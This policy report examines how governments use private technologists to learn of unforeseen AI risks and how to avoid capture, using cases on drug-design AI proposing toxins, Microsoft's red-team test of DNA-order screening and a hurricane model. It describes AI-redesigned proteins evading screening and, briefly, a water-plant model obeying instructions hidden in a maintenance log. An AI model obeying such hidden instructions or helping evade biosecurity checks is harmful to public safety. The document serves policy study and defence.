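# How governments use private technologists to find unforeseen AI risks, and how they can avoid capture

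## What governments want from private technologists, and how advice turns into capture

Governments that want to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence depend heavily on outsiders to identify them. Private companies build and test most frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, so their staff are often the first to see a new ability or a new way of failing. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study for the research institute RAND, describes frontier research as concentrated in private firms and technical progress as faster than policymaking and regulation.

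An agency may therefore learn of a danger late, or never, unless a private technologist reports it. Private technologists are engineers and scientists outside government, at a company or working independently, who have hands-on knowledge of AI systems. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, write of an "information deficit between industry and government". Their example is the European Union's AI Act, whose early drafts failed to address foundation models at all, the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots. (Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer.)

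This dependence can lead to what political scientists call capture, a lasting shift in a public body's decisions away from the public interest and towards the interests of the firms it oversees or consults. The people who know most about a danger often work for the firms that would have to follow any rule about it. An agency needs their help to understand the danger, but if it doesn't check their advice, it may write their employers' preferences into law.

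### Unforeseen risks and the channels that carry them

An unforeseen risk is a danger that the responsible agency had not identified before someone reported it. For example, an engineer might report that a model running a water plant will follow instructions hidden in a maintenance log. That risk is unforeseen if nobody at the agency had thought of it, even if several laboratories already knew about it. A more exact measurement of a known danger does not count. If officials already worry that AI models help criminals break into company networks, a test showing that the newest model does it in an hour instead of a day only refines their estimate of that risk.

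Capture is a greater risk when officials ask about unforeseen risks than when they ask for a measurement. Officials who want a measurement know what to ask and can put the same question to several firms. With an unforeseen risk, they start from a single account, and whoever gives it also frames the problem and often has a remedy ready.

Technologists' knowledge reaches governments by seven main channels:

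- An agency puts a question to a firm. Officials choose the subject, and the firm chooses how fully to answer.
- A company or a researcher sends a voluntary report on something nobody asked about. For an unforeseen risk this is the most direct route, though the sender controls the timing and the contents.
- A developer agrees to let government staff test a model, often before its release, as developers do with the US Commerce Department's testing center and Britain's AI Security Institute.
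- Organizers of public red-teaming events invite outsiders to try to make a system fail or cause harm, in order to find its weaknesses.
- Advisory boards bring company staff together with academics and others to counsel officials regularly.
- Technologists take temporary government posts and work inside an agency for a limited term.
- Companies join in drafting the rules or codes that will later apply to them.

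Most of these contacts have counterparts in older industries. Tai (2019), in the *Administrative Law Review*, lists formal ways in which industries try to persuade regulators, such as advisory committees, comments on draft rules and testimony at hearings, and informal ones, such as personal meetings and social gatherings. Research on trucking, banking and pollution may therefore show how such contacts go wrong.

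### How regulation comes to serve the regulated

The best-known theory of capture is from George Stigler, an economist who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that, as a rule, an industry acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He reasoned that a politically strong industry can use the state's power to coerce for its own gain. It could ask for cash, but new firms would soon enter to share it, so control over who may enter the trade is worth more. For example, when Stigler wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not allowed any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

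Stigler's worked example is the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking traffic from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped the payload at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, and at 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Nationally, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where the average rail haul was long, since trucks mainly threatened short hauls. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

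Stigler's article became the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase in it. Stigler also held that one should infer a rule's purpose from who gains by it. That left behind a bad habit, because almost any rule benefits somebody.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set stricter terms. In their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges it ought to do three things:

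- Offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong.
- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted on purpose, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

A benefit to the industry is weak evidence of capture by itself, because it may result from coincidence, an official's mistake, or a rule that serves the public well.

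Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture may be too strict to use. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls it exceptionally demanding and notes that perhaps no case passes without controversy. Carpenter and Moss name the Civil Aeronautics Board as the closest case and admit that even there the proof remains elusive. They accept that the test may miss some real cases, because they think false alarms are far more common. The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest. Writing in ProMarket, Carpenter suggests inferring it from statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That works for drugs or banks, but when legislators have barely acted on a technology, there are often no such statutes to use.

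Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture the public still gains from a rule, though less than it should, and under strong capture the public would be better off without the rule. They suspect that strong capture is far less common. Capture can loosen rules as well as tighten them. Stigler's airlines wanted barriers against newcomers, but much of what people have called capture in recent decades is the weakening of rules or their enforcement, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. A large AI developer might gain from an expensive testing requirement that small rivals cannot afford, or from having no requirement.

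An expensive requirement may still be a good rule. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's view that rules that benefit health or safety can also hurt competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove a medicine safe and effective far more easily than small ones can. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that agencies lack the expertise to regulate new technologies and turn to industry experts, so the largest technology companies are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. It concludes that lawmakers should mostly rely on general law such as tort and contract. This is a good argument against hasty statutes but a weaker one for doing nothing, because an industry can also lobby for inaction and because a weakly captured rule is still worth having.

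### Capture without bad intent

An industry can end up with favorable rules even if nobody on either side behaves badly. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens in American rulemaking. The law requires an agency to consider everything parties submit on a draft rule but does not limit how much they submit. Companies with money send comments, technical appendices and follow-up memoranda, backed by the threat of a lawsuit. Public-interest groups lack the resources to read it all, so they drop out. The agency is left with a one-sided record and nobody to point out which parts are trivial or wrong.

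Wagner, who worked mainly from pollution rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, calls this information capture. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, or when the dominant companies are not trying to manipulate anyone. Carpenter and Moss would not count the second case as capture, because their definition requires intent. The public gets the same one-sided rule either way, which is a good reason to check whether a rule is one-sided before looking for someone to blame.

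With frontier AI, agencies more often have too little information than too much. Information capture, in a wider sense than Wagner's, happens when an agency depends on facts and analysis that only the industry can supply. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, quoted in Kwak's *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), describes a similar problem, in which an agency acting in good faith may rely on information from the firms it regulates and "lack the means or ability to review that information skeptically". The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) likewise treats policymakers' growing reliance on industry for data as a weakness that sophisticated interest groups can exploit.

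Kwak argues that cultural capture helps explain why American bank regulators so often took the banks' side in the years before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. On this account, regulators more readily adopt a position when it comes from people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, or people in their social circle. Kwak tells of a bank executive who mistook a stranger at a meeting for one of the new consumer-protection officials and introduced himself. The man, who worked for the bank's regulator, answered, "No, I'm one of you."

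Status is probably the mechanism of capture to watch for with AI. Kwak cites a society in which great turtle hunters are listened to more than others on public affairs, though hunting turtles well doesn't show political skill. An engineer who has built a famous model is in a similar position when the discussion moves from what the model does to what the law should require.

The evidence for all this is indirect. Kwak relies largely on experiments, such as one in which trainee officers in the Swiss army placed more trust in members of their own randomly assigned platoon, but researchers can't run that kind of experiment on a banking rule. In a later essay, *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) concedes that regulatory decisions have too many causes for anyone to isolate this one. Studies of industry influence on AI policy face the same difficulty.

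Suppose the engineer who found the flaw at the water plant works for a large AI company. She tells the ministry at once, and the officials ask her what a rule should require. She recommends her own company's test, which runs 10,000 simulated attacks on each model and costs $2 million. A model passes if fewer than ten attacks succeed. She believes in the test, and it works. A $20,000 mechanical lock on the chemical pumps would make most such attacks harmless, and fitting one at all 60 of the country's plants would cost $1.2 million. But she has never worked on pumps, and nobody at the ministry knows enough to suggest the lock. The ministry adopts the test. Her company has already paid for it, but two small competitors can't afford it and leave the market.

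Everything she told the ministry was true, and the water is safer than before. This was not capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nobody at the company set out to skew the rule. But the rule still favors her employer, and the ministry will ask her for advice again when the next danger appears.

### Admitting a third party

A pump engineer with access to the same evidence might have changed that outcome. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, propose building such outsiders into the regulatory process. In their model, called tripartism, a citizens' association, such as a consumer or environmental group, takes part alongside the agency and the firm. To be useful, the association has to see what the regulator sees, because it cannot contest a claim without the evidence behind it.

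Long, trusting relationships between regulators and firms encourage cooperation, but they also encourage capture and corruption. Ayres and Braithwaite explain in an earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), that the usual remedies, such as rotating staff or limiting officials' discretion, also damage cooperation. The proposal instead has a third party watch the relationship, so that it can stay close.

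Part of their case is a game-theoretic model with the odd result that some capture is desirable. A firm can honor the spirit of a rule or evade it, and an agency can enforce the rule flexibly or harshly. They face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains most by exploiting the other's good faith, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The model represents capture as the weight α that the agency gives to the firm's payoff, with 1 − α given to its own.

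In an invented example, each side gets 3 from mutual good faith and 1 from mutual hostility. If one side exploits the other, the exploiter gets 4 and the victim gets −2. The agency gives weight α to the firm's payoff and 1 − α to its own. If it turns harsh on an honest firm, it gains 1 and the firm loses 5, so its net incentive is (1 − α) − 5α, or 1 − 6α. If it punishes an evader, it gains 3 and the firm loses 3, so its net incentive is 3 − 6α. When α is between one sixth and one half, the agency doesn't bully honest firms but still punishes evaders, so a little sympathy for the firm helps both sides. Above one half, the agency stops punishing evaders, and the firm can evade freely.

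A safe range of sympathy does not always exist. If the four payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agency stops wanting to punish once its sympathy reaches one fifth, but it still wants to bully until its sympathy reaches two fifths, so no level of sympathy prevents bullying while preserving the will to punish. The third party's job is to tell helpful sympathy from harmful sympathy and object to the harmful kind. Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical and call for practical trials.

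The third party does not have to attend everything. In the early 1980s one of the two served at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations, which had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the national standards body's committees at a time. It sometimes declined seats on other committees "for the time being" and asked for drafts and minutes. They write that the standards body kept the federation informed because it would probably have found out anyway and caused political trouble. Ross Cheit, a scholar of safety standards, took the opposite view, that what matters is who takes part. For a subject as technical as frontier AI, Cheit's view seems stronger, because a group that only reads the minutes will miss whatever they leave out.

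Somebody must also choose the group. Ayres and Braithwaite discuss letting political parties name their preferred groups in election platforms, or giving citizens vouchers to assign to groups. They acknowledge that critics of three-sided rule negotiations at the Environmental Protection Agency complained of a "closed shop". *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* objects that the scheme underrates the subtle influence of interest groups. A third party that depends on an industry's grants or hopes for its jobs would be no check on that industry.

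Kolt and colleagues propose something similar for AI, but with less access for outsiders. Independent experts from universities and civil society would receive developers' reports on risks, incidents and safeguards, and would advise officials on what to ask for. To protect commercial secrets, only the government would receive details of how a company trains its models. In the water case, the pump engineer would see the results of the attacks but might not learn enough about the model to explain why they worked.

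### Six questions for any case

To judge whether a piece of advice served the public, it helps to know who asked for it, what the technologist found, and whether the finding was new to the agency. A company has less room to steer the advice when the agency picks the subject than when the agency waits for reports. Knowing what was found and whether it was new helps distinguish an unforeseen risk from a better measurement of a known one, which companies have reason to present as unforeseen.

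Somebody with access to the evidence and no stake in the result should check the finding. The water ministry fails this test. It also matters whom the finder told, and when. If criminals could use a flaw, good practice is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix it and gives them time to act before telling the public. The delay protects people, but while it lasts few outsiders can dispute the finder's account.

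The sixth question is what each party stood to gain. A company may want sales, lighter rules, or rules too strict for its rivals to meet. An agency may want early access to models, and may hesitate to offend whoever grants it. Such a motive is a reason to look harder for a second opinion, but it does not prove the advice wrong, since a true warning can also be profitable.

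## AI-designed toxins: a Swiss laboratory's question and Microsoft's test of DNA-order screening

A small American drug company worked out how someone could misuse its AI software to design toxic substances because a Swiss government laboratory had asked it to speak on the subject. Two Microsoft researchers tested whether AI could defeat a safeguard on custom-made DNA, though no official had asked them to.

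### A question from Spiez

Spiez Laboratory is the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Since 2014 it has organized the Spiez CONVERGENCE conferences with the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) explains that the organizers look for research that could affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons, and invite the people who do it. Company scientists, academics and arms-control officials then discuss the research. The biological treaty has no effective process for reviewing new science, so the review depends on countries volunteering to do it.

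In 2020 a Swiss laboratory invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a firm in Raleigh, North Carolina, that uses AI to look for drugs against rare and infectious diseases, to give a talk on how such software could be misused. The firm had not considered the question before. The US National Institutes of Health had helped pay for its machine-learning software, but the Swiss laboratory prompted it to think about misuse.

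Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that Sean Ekins, the firm's chief executive, and Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, then had its program, MegaSyn, look for toxic molecules. MegaSyn proposes new molecules and scores them, and the firm normally uses it to avoid toxic ones. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". MegaSyn produced 40,000 candidates in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. Some were known chemical weapons. Many were new, and the program predicted that many of these would be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

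Ekins and Urbina stopped there. They did not use the computer to narrow the list, and nobody made or tested any of the substances. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University who had no part in the work, thought they were right to stop once they had shown the threat.

The firm presented the result at Spiez in 2021, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it as a commentary in March 2022. Two more authors had joined by then: Filippa Lentzos, a security scholar at King's College London, and Cédric Invernizzi, who worked at Spiez Laboratory and contributed in a personal capacity.

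### How much the drug-design experiment proved

The experiment proved less than the figure of 40,000 suggests. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer-drug design, the firm showed how easily someone can redirect drug-design software and how many candidates the software then produces, but not that any of the new molecules is toxic. The scores are predictions, which are probably least reliable for unfamiliar molecules.

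Several critics went further. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefense at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programs had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may fail in practice. On this view, it was too early to regulate. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called the fear an "unreasonable spectre" because the world already has so many chemical weapons. Asimov Press' *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* responds "Well, maybe" to the firm's phrase "likely deadly molecules".

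The hosts, Brackmann and colleagues, call the result a wake-up call, but they add that known chemical weapons would be easier to make than new ones, and that the treaty would cover a new one anyway. They also recall that people once feared 3D printing could offer a way around export controls on weapons equipment, and that it has not developed that way.

These doubts about the danger from the 40,000 molecules seem right. They are a weaker objection to the claim that drug-design software is easy to redirect, which nobody seriously disputes. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued that a fast supply of candidates could still speed up work on a weapon. That is possible, but if the hard part is making and handling the weapon, a longer list of candidates helps only a little.

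The firm briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, host slides by Ekins titled *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) urged other drug-design companies to pay more attention to the risk. Lentzos hoped the work would be a starting point for policy, but none of these accounts reports a resulting rule. The finding was hard for an agency to act on because it didn't identify a specific weakness that somebody could fix. Journalists still cite the finding. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), in the magazine's Japanese edition, repeats the figure of 40,000 and notes that many scientists think present safeguards are enough.

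The firm had modest commercial interests in the matter. In *Why did we publish on Dual Use of AI?*, Ekins wrote that it had not licensed MegaSyn to anyone, that it was open to using its AI in other fields, and that it was interested in how chemicals such as pesticides and nerve agents break down. The commentary had proposed limits on who may use such software, including waiting lists on which users would have to prove their credentials. These limits would have required little change from the firm, which already kept its software in-house, but more from a competitor that gave its software away. Nothing suggests that this motivated the advice, but it is a reason for officials to ask somebody outside the industry whether restricted access is the right remedy.

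### Microsoft's test of the checks on DNA orders

In the fall of 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a workshop on AI and biosecurity and wanted a concrete case for the participants. He asked Bruce Wittmann, a senior scientist on his team, whether freely available AI tools could redesign a toxic protein to get past the checks on DNA orders.

Those checks exist because many laboratories buy DNA instead of making it. A scientist who has designed a protein sends the matching genetic sequence to a company such as Twist Bioscience, which makes and ships the DNA. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that software first compares each order with sequences linked to known toxins and pathogens. Twist also checks who the customer is. A harmful protein design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein, so the order is a good moment to intervene.

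The software mainly checks whether an ordered sequence resembles a known dangerous one, and AI makes resemblance a less reliable sign of danger. A protein's function depends largely on its shape, and AI tools can propose an unfamiliar sequence that should fold into the same shape as a known toxin. Microsoft compares this to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning.

For their first test, Horvitz and Wittmann generated thousands of variants of one well-known toxin. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz says that Twist and another large supplier, Integrated DNA Technologies, ran the variants through their screening software, which missed thousands of them. *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, puts the number of companies at four. Jacob Beal, whose team at RTX BBN Technologies makes one of the screening programs,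 told the newspaper that 10,000 altered versions had passed easily.

One toxin might have been a special case, so the team repeated the test on a larger scale with 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) reports that three AI models turned these into 76,080 variants, which four developers then ran through their screening software. Nobody made any of the proteins. The researchers used another AI program to predict each variant's shape, then used the shapes to estimate which variants were most likely to work as the originals do.

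Science News reported in *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* that, before the repair, the software recognized nearly all of the 72 original proteins but missed many variants. Some programs already did fairly well, but Wittmann recalls that in some cases the software flagged barely any of the most likely variants. After the repair, the software detected an average of 97% of those variants, according to *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues.

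About 3% therefore still got through. This figure is an average over the programs and covers only the variants that the researchers judged most likely to work. An individual program could miss more. For example, four hypothetical programs that caught 100%, 100%, 98% and 90% would also average 97%, but a DNA company using the last one would miss one variant in ten.

The study also didn't establish how many of the variants would be harmful. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening*, Natalio Krasnogor, a professor at Newcastle University, said the risk deserved serious attention, but that turning a sequence into a working toxin in quantity takes expertise, equipment, time and money, and many of the variants might be impractical to make. James Diggans, the head of biosecurity at Twist, said at a press briefing that "close to zero" people had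 ever tried to order malicious proteins. Twist has an interest in saying so, but if that's true, the repair came before anyone is known to have exploited the flaw.

The finding counts as an unforeseen risk because the particular flaw was new to the officials who heard of it. The general worry was already familiar, and Horvitz was organizing a workshop about it. Horvitz says a biosecurity lead at OSTP called the finding the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

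### Repair first, publication later

The news reached the government through personal contacts. Horvitz had worked with OSTP before and used that connection to find its biosecurity staff. The Tech reports that Greg McKelvey, whom it describes as the biosecurity lead of the National Security Council, came to the workshop with the paper and told the researchers they probably shouldn't distribute it.

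They took the advice and treated the matter as a case of coordinated disclosure, as companies also do with weaknesses in encryption. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's own security chiefs on how to run it. The main steps were these:

- On October 27, 2023, Horvitz and Wittmann completed an internal report on the first toxin, a date given on Horvitz's own page about *The Paraphrase Project*.
- Within one or two weeks of the discovery, by Wittmann's account, the makers of the major screening programs had a first fix, which caught variants of that toxin.
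- For ten months the team worked in confidence on the larger set of proteins and on fixes that would catch them too.
- In about July 2024 it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group that now has more than 40 members in ten countries, and showed them where to get the updated software.
- In December 2024 it released a preprint that left out many details.
- On October 2, 2025, *Science* published the full study.

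The first repair took two weeks at most, but deciding what to publish took well over a year. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes long consultations with government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts, who disagreed. Tessa Alexanian, who co-wrote the study, recalls that some advisers thought such results should never be shared, because the worst outcome could be catastrophic, while others saw no way to build defenses without sharing them. *Science* rejected the first version as too vague to reproduce. This did not surprise Horvitz, because the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing the work.

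For roughly nine months, only a few officials and companies knew about the flaw in the screening software and could question Microsoft's account of it. But the people who made and used the software ran the tests themselves, which provided one serious check on that account. If Microsoft had exaggerated, they would have had the evidence and a commercial reason to say so. In the invented case of the water plants, the ministry heard from no pump engineer, but here people with the equivalent expertise were involved from the start.

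The check was not fully independent, because the same people became co-authors of the study. Of its twelve authors, two worked for Microsoft, most of the others worked for organizations that make or use screening software, one was at a university, and none worked for a government.

### Who controls the sensitive data

To satisfy both *Science* and the people who had urged restraint, the team published the study but restricted access to the most sensitive material, which it sorted into three tiers. The lowest holds the redesigned sequences, the next adds whether the software caught each one, and the highest holds the code that produced the sequences. Alexanian explains that the team asked whether releasing each item would help someone who wanted to do harm do more than they already could. Items that made no difference went into the open paper, which is why it contains much more than the preprint.

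The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, controls access to the data. Applicants give their name, their institution and their reason for wanting the data. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Anyone turned down receives the reasons and can dispute them. The rules also provide for releasing the data once the risk has passed and for transferring control to another trusted organization if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft believes this is the first time a leading scientific journal has formally accepted such a scheme.

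Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme in perpetuity, and IBBIS's technical lead, Alexanian, co-wrote the study. AIChE calls IBBIS a neutral third party, but these ties might make it slow to admit a researcher who hopes to prove the study wrong. This is less worrying because an endowment gives Microsoft less power over IBBIS's future budget than an annual grant would, and because most of the data concerns weaknesses in other companies' software.

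Governments advised on the scheme, but Microsoft's description of it doesn't mention a guaranteed place for them. An agency that has to rely on DNA screening should probably have a standing right to see all three tiers, because otherwise it has to apply like anyone else for the evidence behind a warning it has already received.

### Later tests and a dispute over remedies

A fix like this becomes less effective as AI improves. Diggans would like someone to repeat the study every six months, and pointed out in 2025 that the design tools it had used were already two years old. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*, a paper from June 2026, also argues for regular attempts to defeat the software.

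In July 2026 most of the original team published a harder test in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). They made the suspicious sequences more difficult to recognize and ran them through the four repaired programs. Two programs performed well without further changes and exceeded the standard in US government guidelines. The other two did worse, but improved after their makers upgraded them. The paper also cites laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that the AI tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that both works and escapes the repaired software.

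This is the best evidence so far that the repair worked, but it comes from the people who made the repair, and IBBIS again holds the detailed data. The paper identifies the four programs only by number. That spares their makers embarrassment and avoids giving attackers a hint, but a DNA company choosing between them can't tell which two needed the upgrade. Wittmann and colleagues list the uneven performance as a risk for such buyers.

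They also expect screening by resemblance to become less effective as design tools improve. The alternative is software that predicts what a sequence would do, whatever it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity*, published in May 2026, argues for moving towards such software. According to the July study, nobody has a version ready for use yet.

Better software only helps if companies use it, and AIChE noted in November 2025 that screening was voluntary. In 2024 the US government wrote a framework under which federal research money would go only to DNA suppliers that screen, but Diggans said in the podcast that officials were rewriting it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make DNA, which leaves no supplier to check the order.

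A separate dispute is about who should be responsible for preventing misuse. Wittmann argues for controls on the whole system around biological design and fewer on the AI models themselves, because a model that can design a useful protein can also design a harmful one, and nobody can tell the two proteins apart by looking. The argument has technical merit, but it also suits Microsoft, which works on biological AI models and doesn't sell DNA. Wittmann has also said that offering a solution helps avoid a "knee-jerk reaction" against the tools. Diggans, whose industry would do much of the checking, was pleased to hear Wittmann say that DNA suppliers should not be the only line of defense.

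People outside both industries have also suggested controls on AI tools. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), proposes tiers of access to the design tools, matched to the risk of each tool. It adds that developers who know who their users are can also watch for misuse. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compares this approach with a proposal in *Science* to govern the biological data on which developers train such models. Jaime Yassif, also of NTI, favors tiers for data too, but says it is unresolved whether they should cover only data on human pathogens or much more.

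A government could adopt both these proposals and better screening. But an official who had heard only from Microsoft and the DNA companies would have learned of a good repair to the screening software and had little reason to consider limits on the models. Managed access does slow honest researchers, and it can't recall tools that are already free to download. Microsoft's test used such tools, which is an argument for keeping the checks on DNA orders whatever limits apply to newer models.

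### A government's question and a firm's curiosity

Spiez Laboratory only had to send an invitation to put its question to a small firm whose staff were not used to thinking about weapons. Brackmann and colleagues write that the question "What harm could your research do?" led many speakers to rethink their work, and that researchers' lack of awareness is often more of a problem than their intentions. The government also kept control of the subject. But a broad question tends to produce an illustration, and officials could do little with the striking one that Spiez received.

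Officials could use Microsoft's findings because they exposed a specific fault in a specific safeguard, and the people able to repair it were easy to identify. The work also depended on luck, since Horvitz happened to have the time to pursue a hunch, contacts in the White House, a security department to consult and enough money to endow a nonprofit. A graduate student with the same result might not have known whom to call, or might have posted it online. Alexanian wants a permanent channel that AI developers can use, before they publish, to warn the people who need to respond. This would help such a student far more than it would help Microsoft.

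The better outcome in the second case probably owes more to the kind of finding than to who asked for it. If Spiez had asked its speakers which existing safeguard their software could defeat and who could repair it, one of them might have tested the checks on DNA orders two years earlier. US agencies had been recommending red-teaming for biological defenses since at least 2004, so they could have thought of such a test long before Horvitz needed an example for a workshop.

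## Google DeepMind's hurricane model at the US National Hurricane Center

Private technologists also bring governments opportunities. Since June 2025, the US National Hurricane Center has used forecasts from an AI model developed by Google DeepMind. The center, part of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), issues the official hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. It doesn't regulate Google, so the danger here is that a public agency comes to trust a company's product too much.

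### How the center came to use the model

Before the 2025 season, Google let outside experts run the model on past storms. It did well enough for the center to consider its forecasts in real time, according to Norcross's *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* (2026). Google DeepMind's June 12 launch announcement, *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), says Google also published more than two years of past predictions for anyone to check. Kate Musgrave, a scientist at Colorado State University, and her team evaluated the model and found it comparable to or better than the best existing models, but she wanted to see the result confirmed on live storms.

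The National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its operations in late June 2025, according to Dan Brown, its operations chief, in eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP. On July 2, NOAA and Google announced a research agreement of a kind that NOAA regularly signs with companies. Google supplies forecasts in near-real time and displays them on its website, Weather Lab. NOAA supplies data and output from its own models, and evaluates new versions of Google's model. The two share the results publicly.

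### Learned patterns in place of equations

Traditional forecasting models use supercomputers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, starting from its current state. A single traditional model can rarely predict both where a storm will go and how strong it will get. Vast air currents steer a storm, so global models with a coarse grid predict its track best. A storm's strength depends on processes in and around its compact core, which only regional models with a fine grid capture well.

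Google's model also starts from current conditions, but it applies relationships learned from past weather instead of solving the equations. Google trained it on nearly 20 terabytes of global atmospheric data and on records of nearly 5,000 storms. Google research scientist Ferran Alet explains in *How we’re using AI to help track and predict cyclones* that cyclones are so rare and intense that the team had to change its training method to include them.

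The model projects the weather forward step by step for up to 15 days. Random changes during the calculation give a different scenario each time, and the forecast is the average of these scenarios. The model produced 50 scenarios for each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. One 15-day run takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips.

### The official scores for 2025

After each season the center compares its forecasts with the "best track", its reconstruction of each storm's position and wind strength. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) scores every model on the same set of forecasts, so a model can't gain an advantage by having no forecast for a difficult storm. It includes only model versions that forecasters could have had before their deadline. The comparison leaves out the season's first two Atlantic storms and first five eastern Pacific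 storms because Google's forecasts were not yet available.

Track error is the distance between a storm's predicted and actual centers. These averages are for 2025, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 kilometers). The European model is the physics-based model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

| Ocean | Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
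| Atlantic | Official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Atlantic | Google | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Atlantic | European model | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| Atlantic | US global model | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific | Official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| Eastern Pacific | Google | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| Eastern Pacific | European model | 35.1 | 54.0 | 71.0 | 99.8 | 136.1 |
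| Eastern Pacific | US global model | 30.0 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 119.0 | 159.1 |

In the Atlantic, the Google model's errors were 15–18% smaller than the official forecast's from one to three days ahead, though Cangialosi and colleagues call this margin slight. At five days, the model did slightly worse than the official forecast. In the eastern Pacific, its advantage came at longer lead times and reached 27% at four days. The five-day averages rest on only 59 forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, so one or two difficult storms could account for much of the difference between the oceans.

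Errors also depend on how predictable a season's storms were. The center therefore calculates skill, the percentage by which a forecast improves on a simple baseline that uses only the storm's recent behavior and the record of past storms. In three-day forecasts for the Atlantic, the baseline missed by 293.5 nautical miles and Google's model by 66.5, giving Google's model a skill of 77%. The official forecast's skill was 72%.

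The results for intensity, meaning the storm's maximum sustained wind, were less impressive. These are the average errors in knots (one knot is 1.15 miles per hour), with NOAA's regional hurricane model HAFS-A for comparison:

| Ocean | Forecast | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atlantic | Official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Atlantic | Google | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
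| Atlantic | HAFS-A | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| Eastern Pacific | Official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
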